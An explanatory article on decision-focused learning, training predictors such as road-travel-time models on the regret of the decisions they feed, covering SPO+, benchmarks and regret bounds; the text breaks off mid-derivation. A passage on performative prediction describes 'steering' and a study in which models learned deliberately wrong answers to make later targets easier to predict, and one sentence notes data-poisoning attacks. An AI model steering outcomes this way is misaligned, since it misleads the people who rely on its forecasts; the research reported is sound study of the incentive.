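# Training parts of AI systems on the decisions they feed instead of on their own accuracy

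## What it means to train a component on the decisions it feeds

Decision-focused learning means training a machine-learning model to improve the results of decisions that people or programs make using its outputs. Developers usually train a model to reduce the difference between its outputs and the truth. Much of the theory of decision-focused learning comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with routes, schedules and stock levels, but developers of game-playing programs, chatbots, recommender systems and medical software face the same choice of what to train on.

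A navigation app, for example, uses a trained model to estimate how long each road will take over the next half hour, based on current traffic, the weather and the time of day. A search algorithm then adds up the estimates along the possible routes and picks the route with the smallest total. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the neural network that estimates arrival times in Google Maps. In cities like Sydney, it cut bad estimates by more than 40% compared with the previous system.

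The travel-time model is a *component*, meaning a trained part whose output goes to a later stage of the larger system. The route search is the *decision stage*, meaning whatever turns the component's output into an action. In other systems, the decision stage can be a scheduling program, a training run, another model, or a doctor looking at a risk score.

### Local loss, decision loss and regret

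Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Here, x is the component's input (traffic, weather, hour), c is the list of true travel times, one per road, and ĉ = f(x) is the component's list of estimates. A *local loss* compares ĉ with c, usually by squared error, ‖ĉ − c‖², which doesn't involve routes or drivers.

To write down the alternative, let w stand for a route, as a list with a 1 for each road on it and a 0 for every other road. The trip then takes c·w minutes. Let w*(ĉ) be the route that the search picks when it works from the estimates ĉ. A *decision loss* measures how good the resulting decision turned out to be. The standard one is *regret*, the cost of the decision taken minus the cost of the best available decision:

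regret(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

Both terms use the true times, so the estimates affect them only through the choice of route. Liu (2026) points out in *Decision-Focused Learning* that the shortest possible travel time, c·w*(c), does not depend on the model, so developers who know c in full can drop that term and minimise the true travel time of the chosen route.

In *two-stage training*, developers fit the component on its local loss and then connect it to the decision stage. In *decision-focused training*, they fit it on the decision loss or a substitute for it.

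The two losses can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a driver has two ways home. Route 1 takes 20 minutes, and the planner is given this time. Route 2 takes 18 minutes, but the planner has to use a predictor's estimate.

| | Estimate for route 2 | Squared error | Route the planner picks | Actual trip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 21 min | 9 | Route 1 | 20 min | 2 min |
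| Predictor B | 8 min | 100 | Route 2 | 18 min | 0 min |

Predictor A's estimate of 21 minutes is off by only 3 minutes but makes the drive 2 minutes longer, while Predictor B's estimate of 8 minutes is off by 10 and adds no time. The planner only checks whether the estimate is below 20, so 8 leads to the same choice as 19, and 21 leads to the wrong one.

B's advantage depends on how long route 1 takes. If route 1 took 10 minutes, B's estimate of 8 would still send the driver down route 2, which takes 8 minutes longer, while A's estimate would lead to the right choice. With two routes, an estimate leads to a wrong choice exactly when the alternative's time lies between the estimate and the truth. For A that is any alternative between 18 and 21 minutes, and for B any alternative between 8 and 18. A small prediction error therefore limits wrong choices across many possible decisions, whereas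 a small regret shows only that the errors did little harm in the decisions that actually came up.

A perfectly accurate component would have zero regret in every decision, so nobody would need a second loss. The two losses conflict when errors are unavoidable and training determines where they fall. Liu gives an example with two routes. One has a fixed cost, and the other's cost varies along a curve with some feature x, such as the weather, and is higher than the fixed cost only when x is low. The developer fits a straight line to the curve, which makes it a *misspecified model*, meaning one from a family that does not contain the true relationship. The line with the smallest squared error follows the data well overall, but it puts the switch between routes at x = 4 instead of near x = 1, so every driver between those values takes the costlier route. A line that fits the data much worse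 but crosses the fixed cost near x = 1 gets nearly all the decisions right.

Regret is hard to train on directly. As the estimate for route 2 falls from 25 minutes to 21, the regret stays at 2. It drops to zero just below 20 and stays there for any lower estimate. Most neural networks learn by following the slope of the loss, and here the slope is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, an easier loss that stands in for the decision loss. Ordinary classifiers have long needed a surrogate too, because the number of errors also moves in jumps. Developers of a spam filter, for example, don't minimise the number of misclassified emails directly. They minimise a loss with a usable slope, such as the hinge loss, which also penalises answers that were only narrowly correct. The best-known surrogate for regret, SPO+, becomes the hinge loss when the decision is a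 yes or a no.

### When the output is a probability

Many components output a probability, and statisticians worked out long ago which losses encourage honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution P, announces the distribution Q, and receives a penalty S(x, Q) when the outcome is x. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call S a *proper scoring rule* if announcing Q = P gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives a higher one. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast probability q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If the true probability is p, announcing q instead of p raises the expected penalty by (p − q)².

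Decision losses are also proper scoring rules. Suppose a decision problem assigns loss L(x, a) to action a when the outcome is x, and let a_Q be the action with the lowest expected loss under forecast Q. Scoring the forecast by the loss from that action gives S(x, Q) = L(x, a_Q). If the true distribution is P, no action has a lower expected loss than a_P, so no forecast has a lower expected score than P, and so S is proper. This is Dawid and Musio's proof. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) also gives the converse, that every proper scoring rule is the decision loss of some decision problem, and traces the equivalence to work by Savage from 1971.

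The decision loss is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts other than the true probability can also minimize its expected value. Suppose route 2 takes 15 minutes on a clear road and 35 in a jam. If the forecast probability of a jam is q, the expected time is 15 + 20q minutes, so the planner chooses route 2 over the 20-minute route whenever q is below 0.25. If the true probability is 0.1, every forecast below 0.25 leads to the same average trip of 17 minutes, while a forecast of 0.3 leads to a 20-minute trip. The expected Brier score is lowest only when the forecast is 0.1.

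The proof also assumes that P does not depend on what the forecaster announces. This assumption fails when the announcement influences the decision and, through it, the outcome.

### How consequences reach the component

When a developer trains a component on the consequences of the decisions it feeds, where the data on those consequences comes from determines whether the component can affect what it later learns from.

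The cleanest source is recorded data in which the true values are known regardless of what anyone decided. A power company that scheduled too little generation yesterday still knows how much electricity its customers used. A developer can use such a record to compute the regret of any decision, including decisions nobody made. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) surveys research that mostly uses stored pairs of features and true costs. The component can't influence the data it later trains on, because the dataset was complete before training began.

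Real records are often less complete than that. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2024) notes that travel-time data often come from individual past trips, so the record holds the total time for the route driven but nothing about the alternatives. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of feedback. With full feedback, the developer sees the travel time for every road; with semi-bandit feedback, only the time for each road on the chosen route; and with bandit feedback, only the route's total time. With semi-bandit or bandit feedback, the developer has to estimate the missing times before computing any regret, but the component's behavior doesn't change a log that has already been recorded.

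Alternatively, the developer can train against a simulated or assumed decision-maker. No hospital will let its doctors answer a hundred thousand training queries, so a developer might assume a rule, for instance that the doctor follows any advice that comes with more than 80% confidence. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that anyone who knows how the surroundings respond well enough to simulate them can run as many rounds as they like without affecting the real world. The component's outputs do change what happens inside such a simulation, and they also shape later training data if the simulation carries consequences forward from round to round, but all of that data is artificial. The greater danger is that the assumed rule is wrong, because the component learns what works on the simulated doctor, which may not work on a real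 one.

The remaining source is live outcomes of the decision actually taken. The component can affect the real data it will learn from only with this source, and it can do so in two separate ways.

Decisions can determine which outcomes anyone sees. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can make retraining fail. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, and none changes their behaviour in response to the model, but the bank's current model accepts only one group, a tenth of the total. If the bank could see all the outcomes, retraining would move the model's single parameter to zero, where it accepts everybody. Retraining on the accepted applicants alone moves the parameter to the opposite end of its range, and the bank keeps refusing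 the other nine-tenths.

The other is by changing the world. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert: the app finds a fast side road, a large share of the crowd takes it, and the side road jams. A forecast that alters the outcome it is about is a *performative prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the loss of such a model into two parts. Let D(φ) be the data that arise while the current model φ is in use, and D(θ) the data that arise once a new model θ replaces it. Then

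loss of θ in use = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk is the average loss of a model on the given data. A developer can lower the total by fitting today's data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The term in brackets offers another route, which is to move people to where they are easier to predict. They call that steering. In a somewhat wider sense, *steering* covers any case in which training favours an output for the decision it brings about and not for its truth. A decision loss is not necessary for this. The formula holds just as well when the loss is plain prediction error.

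A model that can steer its targets also does not necessarily learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small prediction task in which giving one deliberately wrong answer made later targets easier to predict. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. When they added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-performing models with copies of the best, the models could learn to steer heavily, even though the loss function had not changed.

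### Where the idea came from

The idea dates back to at least the early 1990s. Bengio (1998, reprinted from 1997), in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, trained a small neural network to help manage a portfolio of 35 Canadian stocks. While the network trained on squared error, its forecasts steadily improved, but profits rose and fell. Bengio then passed the financial result back through a trading module into the network and trained both on it. Over six years of test data, the returns beat a buy-and-hold portfolio by 7.4 percentage points a year, against 2.9 for the network trained on squared error. Some of the difference may come from the trading module, which also learned from the data in the second set-up. Bengio cites speech-recognition work from 1991 that trained modules jointly. Follow-up work stayed largely within finance for almost twenty years,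 until two groups independently developed general versions in 2017. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, worked out how to pass a decision loss back through an optimisation solver into a neural network. They call Bengio's article a "philosophical predecessor". Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave the definition of regret used above, for problems where the quantity to be minimised is a simple sum, as it is for routes.

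### What improves, and what the output still means

Donti and colleagues tested training on the decision loss with more than eight years of records from an electrical grid, where an operator schedules generation for the next 24 hours and a shortage costs a hundred times as much as an equal surplus. Their method lowered that loss by 38.6% compared with two-stage training on squared error with the same data. The gain was 8.6% over a cruder method that kept squared error but gave more weight to the costly examples, though the cruder method's results varied a great deal between runs. In a battery-trading task, the average improvements were not statistically significant.

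Training a component on the decisions it feeds can also make its output less accurate as an estimate. In the grid experiment, the network trained on squared error remained the better forecaster of demand. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that regret does not change when a model multiplies all its cost estimates by the same positive number, so the loss does not keep travel-time estimates in real minutes. This is harmless as long as only the route search uses the estimates. But a navigation app also shows the driver an arrival time, and a driver using predictor B would take the right road but wrongly expect to be home in 8 minutes. Both 2017 papers suggest mixing the two losses, which sacrifices some decision quality on the training data to keep the estimates meaningful to other people.

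## A travel-cost predictor that feeds a route planner

Route planning is the standard test problem for decision-focused training, because it is easy to state and quick to solve. The planner has to

minimise c·w over all w in S,

where S, the feasible set, contains every route from the start to the destination. A list of roads counts as a route if it enters each junction as often as it leaves it, apart from the two ends. The road network stays the same from trip to trip, and only the travel times c are uncertain. Liu notes that matching, ranking and picking the best k items from a list have the same form. So do many packing and scheduling problems, where w must consist of whole numbers.

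A trip's total time is the sum of the times on its roads, so a route's average time across traffic conditions is the sum of its roads' average times. The predictor therefore needs to output only one number per road, its average time given the weather, the hour and so on. The average is usually the wrong number to plan with when costs are not a simple sum, as when a shop loses more from running out of stock than from overstocking.

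### Many predictions, one route

Suppose again that route 1 takes 20 minutes and route 2 takes 18, so c = (20, 18), but that the component now estimates both times. We can plot each pair of estimates as a point, with route 1's estimate on the horizontal axis and route 2's on the vertical axis. The two estimates are equal along the diagonal. The planner takes route 2 for points below the diagonal and route 1 for points above it. The points (20, 18), (20, 8) and (3, 1) all lie below it, so all three lead to the same 18-minute trip.

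Larger networks divide up in the same way. For each route w_j, the predictions that make w_j the fastest choice form the set

N_j = {ĉ : ĉ·w_j ≤ ĉ·w for every w in S}.

This set is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each prediction in it, because multiplying all the estimates by the same positive number doesn't change which route has the smallest total. A grid of 5 × 5 junctions on which drivers can only go east or south has 40 roads and 70 possible routes, so 70 cones fill a 40-dimensional space of predictions.

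Regret is the same for every prediction inside a cone, and at the border between two cones it jumps by the difference in true time between their routes. The zero slope in the two-route example therefore appears on every road network. The slope of the regret with respect to the predictor's weights is a product of three factors: how the regret changes with the route, how the route changes with the estimates, and how the estimates change with the weights. The second factor is zero inside every cone and undefined on the borders. A bigger training set doesn't help, because the sum of step functions is another step function, with more and smaller steps. The same problem arises wherever a decision stage picks one option from a list, including when a language model picks its next word.

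The cones also meet at the origin, where the component predicts zero cost for every road and all routes tie. If the planner happened to break the tie correctly, the regret would be zero even though the component had learned nothing. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by defining the regret of a tie as the regret of the worst tied route.

Prediction error still puts a ceiling on regret. Liu proves this by splitting the regret into two parts:

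regret = (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)) + ĉ·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)).

The last part is never positive, because w*(ĉ) has the smallest predicted time. So the regret is at most the first part, which involves only the errors on roads that either the chosen route or the best route uses, but not both. Errors on other roads add nothing to the regret. For the estimates (20, 21), the upper bound on the regret is 3 minutes and the regret itself is 2.

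### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive their surrogate by raising the regret in two places until it has a usable slope. They start by adding and subtracting twice the predicted time of the chosen route:

regret = [c·w*(ĉ) − 2ĉ·w*(ĉ)] + 2ĉ·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

In the bracket, they replace the chosen route with whichever route makes the bracket largest. In the middle term, they replace it with the truly best route w*(c), whose predicted time is at least as long as that of the route the planner chose. Neither change can lower the total, so the result is never less than the regret:

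SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c·w − 2ĉ·w) + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

The vector 2ĉ − c equals c + 2(ĉ − c), which is what the component would have predicted if its error had been twice as large. SPO+ is how many minutes longer the truly best route would take than the fastest route, with both times calculated from that exaggerated prediction. If the truly best route is still the fastest, the loss is zero.

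SPO+ is convex in ĉ, meaning that it is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips for training to get stuck in. It has kinks, so developers use a subgradient, which at a kink is the slope of any line that touches the curve there and stays below it elsewhere. One subgradient is

2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)).

To compute it, the developer runs the ordinary route search once on the exaggerated prediction and compares the result with the best route. The best route never changes, so the developer computes it only once. With c = (20, 18), the best route is w*(c) = (0, 1), and the values are as follows.

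| Estimates ĉ | 2ĉ − c | Regret | SPO+ | Subgradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 25) | (20, 32) | 2 | 12 | (−2, 2) |
| (20, 21) | (20, 24) | 2 | 4 | (−2, 2) |
| (20, 19.5) | (20, 21) | 0 | 1 | (−2, 2) |
| (20, 8) | (20, −2) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

For (20, 21), route 1 gives 20 − 40 = −20 in the first term and route 2 gives 18 − 42 = −24, so the maximum is −20. Adding 2 × 21 and subtracting 18 leaves 4. Unlike regret, SPO+ falls steadily from 12 to 4 to 1 as the estimate for route 2 improves, which gives training a direction in which to adjust the estimate. The loss is still positive at 19.5, where the planner already chooses correctly, and reaches zero only when route 2's estimate is at least one minute below route 1's, a margin equal to half the true gap between the routes. At (20, 8) the loss is zero even though the estimate for route 2 is 10 minutes off.

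Training moves the estimates against the subgradient, raising the one for route 1 and lowering the one for route 2. A step of half the subgradient takes (20, 21) to (21, 20), where SPO+ is zero and training stops. The driver now gets the right route, but the estimate for route 1, which had been correct, is a minute too high.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises regret under certain conditions. They assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any relationship, travel times that vary continuously and symmetrically around their average, and a single route that is best on average. The vector of average times then minimises SPO+, just as it minimises squared error. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) shows that, under some conditions on the data, a model whose SPO+ loss is close to the minimum also has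 regret close to the minimum.

SPO+ can fail when costs aren't distributed symmetrically around their average. In one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's counterexamples, a planner can take or leave each of two items. Each item has a negative cost, and so is worth taking, half the time. Both costs are around 9 in a quarter of cases and around 1 or −1 in the rest. Each item costs 2 on average, so the planner should leave both. The prediction that minimises SPO+ is (0, 0), which doesn't favour any choice, whereas minimising squared error would have led to the right decision. Travel costs on roads are often lopsided in a similar way because of occasional long jams.

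### Other ways around the flat loss

Instead of replacing the loss, a developer can soften the planner. The usual method adds a small penalty μ‖w‖² to the total time, which makes it cheaper to split the trip between routes than to commit to one. In the two-route example, the share of traffic on route 2 becomes

t = 1/2 + (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)/(4μ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With μ = 1 and estimates of (20, 21), a quarter of the traffic takes route 2, and a small improvement in the estimates increases that share. In larger problems there is no such formula, so the software differentiates the equations that the optimal solution must satisfy and solves the resulting linear system for the slope. The developer removes the penalty once training is over.

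At (20, 25), this method still gives a slope of zero, because the formula produces a negative share and the cut-off sets it to 0. With μ = 1, the softened planner's output changes with the estimates only when they are within 2 minutes of each other. A larger μ widens that range but makes the planner less like the one drivers will use. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) shows that regret generally stays flat over large regions even after softening. It recommends training on a surrogate such as SPO+ even when the planner is soft enough to differentiate. The estimates appear in the SPO+ formula directly as well as through the planner, so the slope does not drop to zero just because the planner's output stops changing.

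Other methods leave the planner alone and disturb its input. The perturbation-gradient losses of Huang and Gupta, which are on Liu's list of surrogates, rest on a fact about z(ĉ), the smallest predicted total. If one adds a tiny multiple h of the true times to the estimates, z rises at the rate c·w*(ĉ), which is the true time of the chosen route. Using a larger step h gives a loss with a slope:

(z(ĉ + hc) − z(ĉ)) / h.

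For the estimates (20, 21) and h = 1, the disturbed estimates are (40, 39), so the planner switches to route 2. The difference between the two chosen routes gives the slope (−1, 1), which points the same way as the SPO+ subgradient. From (20, 25), the planner doesn't switch until h exceeds 2.5, so a smaller h gives zero slope again. An older method, DBB ("differentiation of black-box solvers"), uses the same difference between two routes.

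The disturbance can also be random. The developer runs the planner on many noisy copies of the estimates and averages the chosen routes. If the noise reverses the order of 20 and 21 in 40% of the copies, the average is 60% route 1 and 40% route 2, and this mix shifts smoothly as the estimates change. With very little noise, the calculated slope varies widely from one set of copies to the next. Heavy noise gives more weight to routes the planner would not choose without it. In the benchmark below, FY and I-MLE both use random noise. FY compares the average route with the best one, and I-MLE adds noise to the DBB calculation.

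All of these methods run the planner repeatedly during training. Contrastive and ranking losses mostly avoid this by storing routes found earlier and training the component to predict a lower total for the truly best route than for the other stored routes. According to the survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, running the planner on 5% of the predictions is often enough, which removes about 95% of the planner's computation. One of these losses, pairwise difference, penalises the squared gap between the predicted and true difference in time between two routes. For the prediction (20, 8), this loss is 100, the same as the squared error, because the component predicts that route 2 is 12 minutes faster when it is only 2 minutes faster. The loss therefore keeps differences between routes in real minutes, which SPO+ doesn't.

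A developer can also learn the loss itself. For each training example, the developer tries many predictions near the true travel times, records the regret of each, and fits a smooth, bowl-shaped function to the results. The predictor then trains on that function without calling the planner. A later version trains one model to produce the function from an example's features, so what the model learns about regret from one example can be used for others.

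The mixture of losses that Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest needs careful weighting. If squared error gets weight λ and SPO+ gets 1 − λ, the estimates (20, 8) have a loss of 100λ, and (20, 21) have a loss of 4(1 − λ) + 9λ. The first pair, which leads to the faster road, has the lower loss only when λ is below about 0.04. With more weight on squared error, the second pair has the lower loss because it is closer to the truth, even though it sends the driver down the slower road.

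### Eleven methods on seven problems

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of these methods. They tested two-stage training against SPO+, DBB, I-MLE, FY, a contrastive loss called MAP, three ranking losses, and two softened planners. The softened planners were QPTL, which uses the squared penalty above, and HSD, which uses a logarithmic one. For each method, they chose the settings with the lowest regret on separate validation data, then trained it ten times from different random starting points.

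One of the seven problems is the 5 × 5 grid, which Elmachtoub and Grigas designed. The component is a linear model trained on 1,000 examples to predict 40 road costs from five features. The true costs follow a polynomial of the features, and the linear model becomes more misspecified as the polynomial's degree rises from 1 to 8. In another problem, a neural network estimates the cost of crossing each square of a map from the computer game Warcraft II, and a route search then finds the cheapest path from corner to corner. The scheduling and knapsack problems use half-hourly electricity prices from Ireland between 2011 and 2013.

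| Problem | How two-stage training did |
|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | Lowest regret at degree 1, tied with SPO+ for lowest at degree 2, behind the best methods from degree 4 |
| Investment portfolio | Slightly behind SPO+ except at degree 1, ahead of DBB, I-MLE, FY and QPTL |
| Warcraft maps | Worse than every decision-focused method that ran |
| Scheduling around energy prices | Behind SPO+, FY, I-MLE and MAP, ahead of two ranking losses |
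| Knapsack (choosing items under a weight limit) | Behind SPO+, DBB, I-MLE and both softened planners |
| Matching research papers | About level with most methods in two of three settings |

The seventh problem is to choose a subset of items. Its data contain correct choices but no true costs, so methods that need those costs, such as SPO+, could not be tested on it.

Decision-focused training had its clearest advantage on the Warcraft maps, where two-stage training fell further behind as the maps grew from 12 × 12 to 30 × 30 squares. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues explain that with more squares, the same average error is more likely to change at least one step of the path. On the grid at degree 8, every decision-focused method except pairwise difference beat two-stage training. Pairwise difference may have fallen short because its loss still trains the model to predict differences in minutes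 accurately, which a badly misspecified model can't do.

No method was best on every problem. SPO+ was seldom the worst and often close to the best, which makes it a sensible default. The softened planners did poorly on scheduling, probably because they allow fractions of a job, and the best fractional schedule can differ greatly from the best schedule that keeps jobs whole. Every method did badly on the matching problem, with regret above 80% of the best achievable value, so small differences between methods there mean little.

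Two-stage training was also far faster. On the scheduling problem, SPO+, DBB, I-MLE and FY took almost 100 times as long to go through the training data once, because they had to solve a schedule for each example. The contrastive and ranking losses were much faster than those four methods, but two of the ranking losses did not converge on that problem.

The survey also describes a delivery-routing project in which researchers tried to learn which routes drivers preferred. They found no advantage for decision-focused training and blamed the size of their dataset, which had fewer than 200 examples. In the grid experiments, extra data helped SPO+ a great deal. Elmachtoub and Grigas found that at high degrees, with 1,000 examples, a linear model trained on SPO+ clearly beat random forests, which are much more flexible. With 5,000 examples, the two performed about equally well.

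### Faster and steadier training

Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues tried to reduce the computing time by using DYS-Net, a fast approximate planner that other researchers had developed. Exact solvers for the softened problem spend much of their time factorising large matrices. DYS-Net instead repeats two easy corrections. One adjusts the route so that traffic balances at every junction, and the other sets negative amounts of traffic to zero. DYS-Net also approximates the slope by using the identity matrix in place of one that is slow to compute. All of this runs as ordinary neural-network operations. Components trained on surrogate losses through DYS-Net reached about the same regret as the best existing methods on three types of problem, often in a third of the time.

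The same work explains why some surrogates give more stable decisions than others. A basic contrastive loss stops improving the estimates as soon as the planner picks the right route. In the two-route example, it would stop just below (20, 20), where a tiny change in the input could flip the decision. SPO+ would continue to (20, 19). Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues prove more generally that predictions with a zero SPO+ subgradient tolerate larger disturbances.

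Researchers are still looking for better surrogates. Liu's 2026 tutorial lists several recent ones and a projection method that targets the zero gradient directly, but it describes computation as a central difficulty.

### Estimates that no longer mean minutes

Once the SPO+ loss is zero, it no longer changes the estimates. In the two-route example, (20, 18), (500, 3) and (5, −100) all have zero loss. Negative times are a problem for route planners. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route search, requires travel times that are not negative, and if a loop of roads had a negative total, a planner could keep reducing the route's total time by repeating the loop. In the Warcraft experiment, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues had to add a layer to the network to prevent negative outputs.

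The training data may not determine which estimates the developer gets. Elmachtoub and Grigas fit a straight line to the cost of each of two roads, using 20 data points and one feature. Any pair of lines that cross where the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9, with the correct road cheaper on each side, has zero regret on the data. Someone who used such estimates to find out which road needs widening would be misled.

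Estimates like these are also hard to reuse. Suppose route 1 consists of a 5-minute road followed by a 15-minute road, and route 2 of two 9-minute roads. The component gets route 2 right but swaps the times on route 1, estimating 15 minutes and then 5. Both totals are correct, so regret and SPO+ are zero, and no loss computed only from the totals of complete trips can detect the mistake. Then the city opens a one-minute link between the midpoints of the two routes. The fastest trip now takes the first half of route 1, the link and the second half of route 2, for 5 + 1 + 9 = 15 minutes. The planner's estimate for that trip is 25 minutes, so it chooses the first half of route 2, the link and the second half of route 1, a trip estimated at 15 minutes that actually takes 25. Squared error on the individual roads would have been 200 even before the link opened, so two-stage training would have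 penalized the swap.

Geometrically, the link added two routes to S and changed the cones. Benchmarks rarely test for such changes. In the grid problem, the network, start and destination are the same in every example, while a delivery company has new addresses every day. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues list transfer to related tasks among the field's open problems. In the closest work they describe, Tang and Khalil train one component on several tasks at once. It performed well on those tasks, especially when data were scarce, but they did not design the training for new tasks.

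If the component also predicts part of the constraints, such as how much space is left in a van, a wrong estimate can produce a plan that nobody can carry out. Developers handle this by adding the cost of repairing the plan to the regret.

A change in the data can be harmless or serious depending on where it falls. In Liu's example of a fixed-cost route and a weather-dependent one, raising the weather-dependent route's cost by 5 in conditions where it is already more expensive changes no decision, although standard statistical measures would show a large shift. A much smaller change near the point where the two costs cross can make the planner choose the more expensive route. This suggests collecting new data where the predictions lie close to a cone border, and at least one method in the survey collects true costs only for those cases.

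There is little direct evidence on how well decision-focused components perform under such changes. The survey cites one group that bounded how much regret can grow when the true costs in the test data are noisier than those in training, and that proposed training against an imagined opponent who adds the most harmful noise. Another group showed that an attacker can damage these components by tampering with the training data. Such attacks take a lot of computation to design, but attacks built against two-stage models also worked on decision-focused ones.

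A robust planner handles the problem by considering a range of possible travel times and picking the route whose worst case is least bad. A distributionally robust planner does the same with a range of probability distributions. If route 2 could take from 14 to 22 minutes, a robust planner would take the 20-minute route, losing 2 minutes on a day when route 2 takes 18 and saving 2 when it takes 22. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues found little work that combined robust planning with decision-focused training, partly because worst-case losses are harder to minimise even in ordinary machine learning. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) extends Elmachtoub and Grigas's framework to robust planning, using linear prediction models and the SPO+ loss.

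## Regret bounds for the route planner: when accurate prediction wins

A regret bound is a proven limit on how much time a trained planner can waste on trips outside its training data. Most bounds shrink as the number of training examples, n, grows, and the rate is important. To halve a bound, a developer needs four times as much data if the bound is proportional to 1/√n, but only twice as much if it is proportional to 1/n.

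Let f*(x) be the list of true average travel times given the features x, such as the weather and the hour. Most of the bounds below compare the chosen route with the route that has the smallest total under f*(x), not with the one that turned out fastest, because no component can foresee every accident. A component that outputs f*(x) therefore has zero regret, even if a crash makes another route quicker that day.

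### From prediction error to regret

The previous section showed that the regret is at most (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists of numbers is never larger than the product of their lengths, where a list's length ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squares. Liu uses this to finish the proof:

regret ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ · ‖w*(ĉ) − w*(c)‖ ≤ diam(S) · ‖c − ĉ‖.

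Here diam(S), the diameter of the feasible set, is the largest distance between any two routes. On the 5 × 5 grid every route uses 8 roads, so two routes with no road in common differ on 16 roads, and the diameter is √16 = 4. If all 40 estimates are off by one minute, the prediction error is √40 ≈ 6.3, and the bound limits the regret to about 25 minutes. The regret can't actually exceed 16 minutes, because only errors on roads where the two routes differ affect it, and there are at most 16 of those.

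The same bound holds with f*(x) in place of c, so a developer can use known results about prediction error to bound regret. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that when the model family contains f*, the average error of a least-squares fit shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The regret of two-stage training must then shrink at least that fast. If the model is misspecified, the error levels off, and so does this bound.

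### Bounds for decision-focused training

A model can do well on its training trips by luck. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, limit how misleading the training result can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

average regret on new trips ≤ average regret on training trips + 2ω√(2η ln(n m²)/n) + ω√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

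This bound measures regret against the route that was actually fastest. The number of routes is m, and ω is the largest possible difference in time between the slowest and fastest routes. The Natarajan dimension, η, measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of traffic situations that can each be assigned two different routes so that, whichever of the two is picked for each situation, some model in the family leads the planner to choose all the picked routes. For linear models that predict d road times from p features, η is at most dp.

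On the grid, d = 40, p = 5 and m = 70. With 1,000 examples the middle term is almost 5ω, which guarantees nothing, because regret can never exceed ω. The term drops below ω only at about 30,000 examples. The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution of traffic. But it grows slowly with the number of routes, because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. A 10 × 10 grid has 48,620 routes instead of 70, but ln m rises only from 4.2 to 10.8.

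El Balghiti and colleagues get better bounds when the feasible set is round, such as when an investor may choose any portfolio whose variance stays below a limit. The best decision then changes smoothly with the prediction, except near a prediction of zero, where a small change in the prediction can reverse the decision. Their second bound adds a penalty for predictions close to zero, but if the developer limits the size of a linear model's weights, the bound either doesn't depend on the number of features or depends on it only through a logarithm. This bound doesn't apply to sets of routes, because they have corners.

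Hu and colleagues sharpen the first bound slightly. Suppose the family contains the truth and the developer finds the model with the lowest regret on the training data. Then

average regret ≤ C·B·√(ν ln(m + 1)/n).

C is a fixed constant, B is the length of the longest decision vector (√8 on the grid), and the costs are scaled so that ‖c‖ ≤ 1. The dimension ν, another measure of flexibility, is the largest number of questions of the form "is this weighted sum of the predicted times at most t?" for which models in the family can produce every combination of yes and no answers. It is never smaller than η, and for linear models it is also at most dp.

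They also prove a matching lower bound. Take any training method that picks from a set of route-choosing rules with Natarajan dimension η. For n ≥ 4η, there is some distribution of traffic for which one of the rules is optimal and yet the method's average regret is at least

(ρ / 2e⁴) · √(η/n),

where ρ is the smallest distance between any route and a mixture of the others. No method can therefore guarantee better than 1/√n on every problem. Two-stage training has the same 1/√n guarantee as decision-focused training, apart from logarithms, so these bounds give no reason to prefer either.

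### Fast rates when near-ties are rare

The worst cases behind the lower bound contain routes whose average times are so close that n examples can't show which is faster. A real road network doesn't become more finely balanced as the developer collects more data. Hu and colleagues therefore look at Δ(x), the gap in average time between the best route and the next best, and assume that

P(0 < Δ(x) ≤ t) ≤ (γt/B)^α for every t > 0.

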